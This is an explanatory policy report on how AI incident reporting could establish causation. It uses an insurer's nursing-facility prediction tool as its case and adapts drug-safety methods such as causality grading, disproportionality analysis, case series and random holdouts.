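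The last label comes from a scheme by MIT researchers that sorts risks by the entity responsible, the intent and the timing (AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The researchers call it a causal taxonomy, but its "entity" field records whom or what a source *presents* as the main cause, so in Walter's case the label reflects how STAT told the story. A newer copy of the record, the AI Incident Database's *Incidente 501*, adds a field for the AI system involved. That field contains "AI-enabled decision support systems" and no product name or version.

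The record's fields omit some of the article's best evidence about cause, including the NaviHealth medical director's reference to the prediction two days before the denial. They also leave out the company's statement that the tool does not decide coverage.

An analyst would still need to know what the medical director would have decided without the prediction, and how similar patients fared when their insurers kept paying. The record also doesn't separate Walter's financial loss from harm to her health.

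The AI Incident Database's record of the class action over the same tool, *Incident 608*, has 21 news reports, while the record of Walter's case has one. The larger count overstates the difference in evidence, because 18 of the 21 reports cover the lawsuit and so largely repeat one complaint. The record's description also repeats the 90% error rate alleged by the plaintiffs.

The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects incidents from the news, has the same weakness. Its entry *UnitedHealthcare Faulty AI Denial Lawsuit Advances in Federal Court* (2025) classifies the case partly because the tool "allegedly led to denial of necessary medical care". The news that day, that a judge had let part of the lawsuit proceed, added no evidence that the tool had harmed anyone.

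### Europe's duty to report

Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider, usually the company that developed a high-risk AI system, to report serious incidents to a national authority. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, and the draft guidance counts any condition that puts someone in hospital or prolongs a hospital stay. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the provider must report once it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days if someone has died.

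Fifteen days is enough time to read a patient's file but far too little to study outcomes, so the provider may send an incomplete report and add to it later. The draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has boxes for initial, follow-up and final reports. It also has separate fields for the dates of the incident and its detection, which would have prevented the confusion over 2019 and 2023 in Walter's record.

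Before telling the authorities, the provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. An investigator who wants to rerun old cases needs the original software, configuration and logs, but the rule applies only after someone has identified a serious incident.

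The reporting duty in Article 73 will probably have no practical effect before December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the start date, which is still formally correct, but only providers of high-risk systems have to report. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from July 2026, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

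Even then, it will not cover many existing tools, because a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

### Would an insurer's tool be covered?

The list of sensitive uses includes deciding, on behalf of a public authority, who gets public benefits and health services, and assessing risk and setting prices in health insurance. A European equivalent of nH Predict would probably be on the list if it served a public insurance program. It is unclear whether the list covers a tool that only handles a private insurer's claims.

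For insurers that must already report computer failures under EU financial rules, the Commission's draft would limit AI Act reports to infringements of fundamental rights that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale". An insurer whose tool systematically refused people from certain neighborhoods might have to report. If the tool sent patients home too early regardless of who they were, the injuries might not be reportable under the AI Act.

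Human review would not necessarily break the causal link between the software and the harm. The draft's examples of indirect harm include a physician who makes a wrong diagnosis because of a faulty image analysis and a lender who refuses a loan because of a faulty score. But the draft excludes harm due to wrong and unexpected use, so a company could argue that the software gave only a guide and that managers misused it as a target. NaviHealth would have had trouble making that argument because it both built the tool and set the targets.

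A report may also never be started, because the AI system's provider often can't see the harm. The insurer must tell the provider about any serious incident it identifies, but it has no reason to identify one unless it connects its records of ended coverage with the hospital's records of patients who returned. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, which could reveal such a pattern. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

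### US state laws

The main state laws on reporting serious AI incidents would not cover nH Predict. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, generally within 15 days. These incidents include deaths or injuries that result when a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also applies to the largest models and requires reports within 72 hours.

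Even if an insurer built a claims tool on one of these models, a thousand injuries that followed a thousand separate denials would not be a single incident.

As first passed, Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that help make decisions about insurance and health care, and it required companies to notify the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination. That duty would not have applied to a tool that shortened every patient's stay by the same amount. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

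Federal law might also block state reporting rules for Medicare Advantage plans, as it did five of the claims against UnitedHealth. Federal supervision of the plans relies on audits. In a 2024 memo, which the AI Incident Database files as a response to Incident 608, Medicare's administrators warned plans that they would monitor for improper coverage criteria. Penalties range from warning letters to fines and limits on enrollment. These audits can find improper denials, but they do not measure what happened to the patients.

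### What the reports leave out

Incident reports rarely record how many people a system affected. CSET's harm framework, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, left the severity and spread of harm to future versions. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

A rising count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases could have led to harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, attributes a surge in incidents to wider use of AI and suggests that current approaches to preventing harm may be falling short. They may be, but if incidents doubled while use tripled, the risk per use would have fallen by a third. The inspector general's proposal that Medicare collect data on every prior authorization request would supply the number of cases for one kind of decision.

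News coverage also determines which harms enter the databases. Among the incidents that CSET classified, 82 were in information and communication, 15 in health and social work, and seven in finance and insurance. Those figures may reflect what reporters noticed as much as where AI did harm. Incident 501 names only Walter, although the same STAT article described the similar case of Dolores Millam.

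These records are poorly suited to harm that is visible only in a group's average. CSET's annotators recorded whether a specific person who suffered the harm could be identified, at least in theory. According to the AI Incident Database's field description, the answer is "no" if the harmed people can only be described as a group. Extra returns to hospital that show up only in a comparison of rates would therefore be marked "no".

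AI incident reports describe what happened after a decision but not what would have happened under a different procedure. A report could at least name the previous procedure and state how often patients had the same outcome under it. The comparison would be rough, but an analyst could check it.

### A small risk for a million people

Suppose the new score from the earlier example applies to a million people. Without it, 150,000 of them would return to hospital. The score leads the insurer to deny 100,000 more people, and 40,000 of those go without care, which raises their risk of returning from 15% to 20%. That adds 2,000 returns. The table assumes that 15% of each group would have returned without the score, and that no denial prevents a return.

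| Group | Returns to hospital | Returns the score caused | Chance that the score caused any one return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 people scored | 152,000 | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| The 100,000 denied because of the score | 17,000 | 2,000 | 12% |
| The 40,000 who went without care as a result | 8,000 | 2,000 | 25% |

The provider cannot identify the last two groups without redoing the decisions with the score removed. Even if it did, the chance that the score caused the return to hospital would be only one in four in a typical case. A provider that reports when a causal link is more likely than not would have nothing to report in most of these cases, even if it assessed each one honestly. If it reported every return to hospital instead, 150,000 of its 152,000 reports would describe events that the score did not cause.

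A few files might contain stronger evidence, such as a fall days after a patient went home against her doctor's advice. The authority would then receive a handful of reports and might reasonably conclude that the problem was rare. But comparing these million people with a million similar people whom the tool did not score would have about a 98% chance of detecting the increase.

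## Methods from drug safety that could work for AI incident reports

Drug regulators have long had to judge from scattered reports whether a medicine caused harm. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report people who fell ill after taking a medicine, many of whom would have fallen ill anyway. Regulators grade individual reports, search all the reports for patterns, and test the most worrying patterns in studies that include people who did not take the drug. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses reporting systems for vaccines, aircraft and vehicles alongside reporting for AI. Automated decisions differ from drugs in ways that affect all three steps.

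### Grading a single report

Two methods of grading are in frequent use, according to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, which cites a review that counted 34. One comes from the World Health Organization's drug monitoring program. Its guide, from WHO-UMC, asks an assessor to place each report in a category:

| Category | Timing | Other causes | What happened when the patient stopped the drug |
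|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | A plausible recovery and, if necessary, a relapse on taking the drug again |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | A clinically reasonable recovery |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | Unknown or unclear |
| Unlikely | Improbable | Plausible | Not needed |

Two further categories cover reports that need more data and reports that nobody can assess because the information is missing or contradictory.

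The other common method, the Naranjo score, dates from 1981 and adds up points for ten questions. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful one. An unknown answer scores zero.

The next table adapts the questions to a coverage denial and scores the case of Carol Clemens, who went home after a denial and fell three days later. The scores assume that hospital records confirm the complaint's account of her brain bleed.

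| Question about a drug | Question about a denial | Points for yes / no | Clemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports link the drug to this reaction? | Do sound studies link the loss of this care to this harm? | +1 / 0 | 0 |
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | Did the harm follow the loss of care? | +2 / −1 | +2 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping it? | Did the patient improve when care resumed? | +1 / 0 | 0 |
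| Did the reaction return with the drug? | Did the harm return when care stopped again? | +2 / −1 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | Could something else have caused it? | −1 / +2 | −1 |
| Did a placebo produce the same reaction? | Did the same harm follow a denial that left the care unchanged? | −1 / +1 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | Do records confirm that the patient went without care? | +1 / 0 | +1 |
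| Was the reaction worse at a higher dose? | Was the harm worse when the patient lost more care? | +1 / 0 | 0 |
| Had similar drugs caused it in this patient before? | Had an earlier loss of care harmed this patient in the same way? | +1 / 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | Do medical records confirm the harm? | +1 / 0 | +1 |

Clemens scores 3, which makes the denial a "possible" cause of her fall. The rating is the same under the WHO-UMC categories, because the collapse that first put her in the facility could also explain a fall at home. If the ambulance crew's notes ruled out another collapse, the fifth answer would change from −1 to +2 and her score would rise to 6, which is "probable".

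No single fall could score more than 7, because five of the questions require the harm to come and go, vary with the amount of care lost, or happen more than once. The method therefore suits reversible harms better. One of Huberty's clients, a stroke patient, had his therapy interrupted during an appeal. If his therapists' notes showed that he walked less far each week without therapy and improved when it resumed, that pattern would be much stronger evidence than the timing of one fall. Deliberately repeating an exposure is rarely ethical in medicine, but insurers sometimes deny the same patient's care several times, so an investigator may find a repetition in the file.

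A report about a denial also needs two causality grades. A drug report names the drug the patient took, but a report about nH Predict needs evidence both that the denial caused the harm and that the score caused the denial. In Clemens's case, the link between the denial and the harm is "possible". The link between the score and the denial needs more data, because the evidence would be in her insurer's records of who saw the score and when.

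Even trained assessors often disagree about whether a drug caused a reaction. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators used a newer questionnaire to grade the same 37 published cases. Their agreement score was 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The information assessors need is also often missing. In *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the scale's ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time.

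WHO-UMC's guide warns that no grading system has produced a reliable estimate of how likely a causal link is. A grade of "probable" therefore does not mean the probability of causation is above 50%, and a court should not read it that way. Grading is still worth adopting for AI incidents because it requires the person filing the report to record the timing, the other possible causes and what happened when care resumed. The public record of Frances Walter's case has no fields for the last two.

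### Finding a pattern in many reports

One report of a patient returning to hospital after a denial means little. A regulator with thousands of reports can check whether one tool attracts an unusual share of them. Drug regulators call this disproportionality analysis. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports that mention a return to hospital | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool under suspicion | 40 | 160 | 200 |
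| All other tools | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Returns to hospital make up 20% of the reports on this tool and 5% of the reports on the others. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio:

(40 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 2,000) = 4

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that flags a drug when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic is at least 4. The chi-square measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. The tool easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-square of about 66.

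The ratio compares reports with other reports, so it does not mean that the tool's patients are four times as likely to return to hospital. The table leaves out patients who had no trouble. As *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) points out, these databases do not include people who took no drug. If a tool doubled every kind of harm and people reported each kind equally readily, the shares would not change and the ratio would be 1.

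The choice of comparison tools can also produce a ratio of 4. Patients in nursing facilities have just left hospital, so complaints about any tool used there are likely to mention a return to hospital. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 other reports concern nursing facility tools, and 60 of those mention a return. That share is 20%, the same as for the tool being tested, so the ratio falls to 1. This comparison requires many reports on similar tools, and existing AI incident databases hold few on health care or insurance.

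### How publicity creates a signal

In the invented example, suppose the tool had 168 reports last year, of which eight mentioned a return to hospital. That is about 5%, the same as for other tools. Then a television program interviews a family whose father went back to hospital after a denial. Thirty-two other families, whose relatives would have returned to hospital anyway, file reports after seeing it. Now 40 of the tool's 200 reports mention a return to hospital, and the ratio is 4, although the tool has not changed.

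New Zealand's experience shows how large this effect can be. In 2017 its drug-funding agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of side effects that followed. Reports averaged six a month before any news coverage and 79 a month over four months in which television news ran stories about patients' complaints. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

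MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice more symptoms and blame the drug for them. Some patients may instead have reported genuine problems that they had not thought worth reporting earlier, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

A change to a thyroid drug produced a similar surge. According to bpac, a New Zealand organization that advises doctors on prescribing, the national center received 43 reports in the eight months or so before media coverage began in June 2008, and 419 in about seven weeks afterward.

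An investigator can repeat the calculation using only reports filed before the news coverage began. In the example, that brings the ratio back to about 1. But journalists may have written about the tool because it was harming people, so the later reports are still worth checking against medical records. For nH Predict, the STAT series and the class action would make any count of reports after 2023 hard to interpret.

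Raw totals are even less reliable than ratios. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two instances of harm, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 were individual cases, so nearly all of the increase in instances came from the other six, which were safety tests and stories that combined many cases. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how much more dangerous chatbots became.

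### How reports stopped a rotavirus vaccine

The RotaShield vaccine shows how useful reports can be when a study follows quickly. The United States licensed it in August 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhea. In trials before then, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Chance could explain that difference, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the package insert as a possible reaction.

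By early June 1999, the US database for suspected vaccine reactions had received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with four after all other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to the CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. Most of the ten infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The CDC asked a California health plan for its data and began two larger studies.

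There were 15 reports by July 7. To judge whether that was too many, CDC estimated how many cases would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and about 51 in every 100,000 infants normally had the condition each year:

1,500,000 × (51 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 52 ≈ 15

The number of reports was therefore no higher than chance would produce. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably higher. The California data also suggested an increased risk, though weakly. Infants there had 5.7 times the usual risk in the week after a dose, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 50. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* stated that the data "suggest but do not establish" a causal link and recommended postponing the vaccine. Postponement had little downside because the rotavirus season was four to six months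 away in most of the country.

By the end of 1999 the database held 112 reports of infants who had fallen ill before mid-August. Medical records confirmed 95 of them, so here the publicity had prompted reports of genuine cases.

Two studies established that the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield caused intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, in some infants. One compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 similar infants who did not, in 19 states. Vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop it three to seven days after the first dose. The other study followed 463,277 children in health plans and found a rate 30 times as high after vaccination. Both estimates had wide margins of error, but even the low ends were well above 1, the ratio that would mean no added risk. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew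 it in October 1999.

CDC says this succeeded because the harm was distinctive, came soon after the dose and was frequent enough to detect. In an ordinary week, only about one infant in 100,000 develops intussusception. Returns to hospital after a nursing facility stay are far more common, so a few extra would be hard to notice in the reports. Reports on automated decisions would work better for faults that leave an unusual trace, such as a denial letter that cites another patient's diagnosis.

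### Comparing patients with themselves

A self-controlled case series uses only people who suffered the harm and compares how often it happened soon after the exposure with how often it happened at other times. Researchers also used this design on the RotaShield infants and estimated that the rate in days three to 14 after the first dose was about 29 times the baseline rate.

For coverage denials, an investigator could take 100 patients who each had one fall that required hospital treatment and follow each of them for 100 days. Suppose that 25 of the falls happened in the ten days after the insurer ended coverage and 75 happened in the other 90 days. The ratio of the two daily rates is

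(25 ÷ 75) × (90 ÷ 10) = 3

The design compares each patient only with herself, which removes every difference between patients that stays the same over the period, such as age or a long-standing illness. That would eliminate much of the confounding in a comparison of denied and approved patients.

But the design fails if worsening health triggers the denial. Insurers may end coverage when a patient stops making progress in therapy, and a patient who is losing strength is also more likely to fall. Suppose denials are harmless, but 30 of the 100 patients weakened, lost coverage for that reason and fell within ten days. The other 70 falls are spread evenly, with seven in the ten-day window and 63 outside it. The ratio is then (37 ÷ 63) × 9, or about 5.3, so denials appear to raise the risk of a fall about fivefold even though they are harmless.

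Falls can also affect the timing of denials. A fall in the facility may persuade the insurer to keep paying, so fewer falls appear in the days just before coverage ends. Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington (2026), in *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies*, calculated the size of the resulting bias for vaccines. In their example, an event in the ten days before a planned dose always postpones the dose until after the study ends, and a harmless vaccine appears to raise the risk by 12.5%. Leaving out the ten days before each dose corrects this, but if the delays are short, it makes a harmless vaccine look protective, with a ratio of 0.89.

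According to Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Core Concepts*, the standard design also suits sudden events better than gradual ones and does not work for deaths, since a death ends the observation. It could be used to study falls and emergency visits, but not slow loss of mobility. Anything that changes over time can still distort the results. For example, most patients' risk declines as they recover from their hospital stay.

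An investigator could compare each patient's emergency visits in the weeks after a delayed refill with the same patient's visits at other times. This comparison would be much more convincing if the timing of the delay did not depend on the patient's condition. For example, when a drug plan introduces an authorization rule on January 1, the date is unrelated to any member's health that week.

### Following everyone in linked records

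A cohort study follows exposed and unexposed people and counts the harm in both groups. It can estimate how many people a rule harmed, which the self-controlled design cannot do on its own. Health insurers' records make such studies fairly quick. *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* examined two later rotavirus vaccines among infants in three health plans. Researchers searched the plans' billing codes for possible cases and then checked the medical records.

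The same approach would suit automated coverage decisions, because an insurer that pays for a nursing facility stay also pays for any later hospital stay. However, billing records that show an infant received a vaccine do not normally show that software scored a patient, which version it was or what it predicted. Adding that information would be the most useful change a regulator could make, since researchers could then apply the designs they already use for insurance data.

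Because of confounding, such a study would still need a comparison group that the tool left unscored for reasons unrelated to the patients' health.

### What an AI reporting scheme would need

Incident forms mostly require the people filing them to explain a single failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes a European Commission template in which they answer "What went wrong with the system?" and give the likely cause. Under the OECD's framework, they state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Few of them could answer these questions for a coverage denial, so a reporting scheme should instead collect the facts someone else would need to answer them.

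| What to record | For a tool that forecasts nursing facility stays | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of decisions | Patients scored, approved and denied each month | Calculate rates instead of counting complaints |
| Version and threshold log | The date of every change to the software, its cut-offs and any staff targets | Rerun old cases and compare periods correctly |
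| Override record | What the coordinator recommended, what the physician decided, and whether each had seen the score | Test how far the score changed decisions |
| Stated comparison | The previous procedure and its rates of denial and return to hospital | Estimate what would have happened without the tool |
| Link to outcomes | A code that connects each score to later hospital bills, deaths and assessments of function | Run a cohort study |
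| Start-up plan | Which regions start when, and which cases reviewers decide without the score | Compare similar patients with and without the tool |

Patients also need to know that a tool was involved. Someone with a rash can read the name of the drug on the bottle. A denial notice should likewise name the tool and its version, so that a family or doctor can include both in a report.

The counts should answer a question stated in advance. Mengesha and colleagues suggest the form "Among [people] that [are exposed], how many [harms] per [period]?" For nH Predict, the question might be "Among patients whose nursing facility stay the tool scored, how many per year returned to hospital within 30 days?" Asking the same question about patients whom no tool scored would provide a comparison. Keeping one entry per software version, with a running count of affected patients, would avoid treating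 a thousand similar denials as either one incident or a thousand.

If a regulator could require only some of these items, it should include the start-up plan. Analysts can often recover counts and outcomes from insurance records years later, but they cannot create a comparison group once the tool has been used on every patient. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing the monitoring plan before deployment, with alert thresholds and criteria for withdrawing the system. These ideas have had little testing in practice, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence from live monitoring of medical AI.

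### Staged rollouts and random holdouts

An insurer can introduce a tool region by region, in an order chosen by lottery. This makes comparisons between early and late regions much more trustworthy, because the insurer can't have chosen to start where stays were unusually long.

A random holdout keeps a small, randomly chosen share of cases on the old procedure. Suppose a tool scores 200,000 nursing facility stays a year and the insurer hides the score in 10% of them. Reviewers decide those 20,000 cases from the medical records alone. If the score raises denials from 12% to 22%, one week of cases would be enough to detect the increase.

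Effects on health take longer to detect. If 15% of patients normally return to hospital, a year of data would reliably reveal a rise of about 0.75 percentage points. Detecting a rise of 0.2 points, as in the earlier example of a score that adds denials, would require about 2.8 million stays. A regulator could reach that number sooner by pooling holdouts from all the insurers that use the same tool.

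A coordinator who sees predictions for most patients may apply what she learns to the held-out patients, which would make the predictions look less influential than they are. If managers judge staff on how closely their patients' stays match the predictions, as NaviHealth did, they must exclude the held-out patients from that calculation. Holding out whole nursing facilities instead of individual patients would reduce both problems, but the study would need more patients.

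### The ethics of holdouts

The most serious objection to a holdout is that it experiments on sick people without their consent. But an insurer that starts using the tool for all patients at once is also trying something unproven on them, in a way that makes any harm difficult to detect. The held-out patients get the review procedure that all patients had before. The lottery decides only whether the reviewer sees a score, so both groups keep the same coverage criteria and right to appeal. An insurer should never use a lottery to refuse care that a patient qualifies for.

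This defense holds only while nobody knows which procedure is better. If the score turns out to help patients, continuing the holdout deprives some of them of the benefit, and if it harms them, continuing to use it is worse. The insurer should agree on stopping rules in advance and have an independent board, not its own managers, examine the results. Asking every patient for consent may be impractical, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused. Telling members about the trial and getting an ethics committee's approval would be a reasonable minimum, although some people will think individual consent is necessary.

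### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Logs and counts should be cheap for an insurer that already stores its decisions. A holdout costs more, because the insurer gives up any savings from the tool in those cases. If a day of care costs $300 and the score shortens the average stay by one day, using it on 180,000 stays would save about $54 million, and leaving it out of the other 20,000 would cost $6 million. That is a modest price for finding out whether the tool cuts unnecessary days or days that patients need. A small company whose tool handles a few hundred cases a year could not learn much from a holdout, so a regulator could reasonably require only the logs and counts.

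Linking scores to medical records creates a privacy problem. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after an organization replaces names with codes. Counts of decisions need no personal data, however, and an insurer or government agency could link the records internally and release only the totals. Drug regulators already divide their data in a similar way. Cutroneo and colleagues report that the public can download the standard fields of the US drug reaction database, but the written accounts of each case are confidential and researchers may have to request them.

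Companies will also object that the records would expose trade secrets. The scheme does not require source code, and version numbers, dates and staff targets reveal little about how a model works. A neutral expert could rerun old cases on the company's own computers. Thresholds are more sensitive, because facility staff who know them may adjust patients' assessments to get past them. The company could give current thresholds to the regulator in confidence and publish them once they are no longer in use.

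Companies may also fear that reporting incidents conscientiously will make them look the most dangerous, as it would if journalists or regulators ranked tools by the number of reports. If a regulator had counts of decisions and outcomes for every tool, it could rank them by rates instead, and a company would gain little by discouraging complaints.
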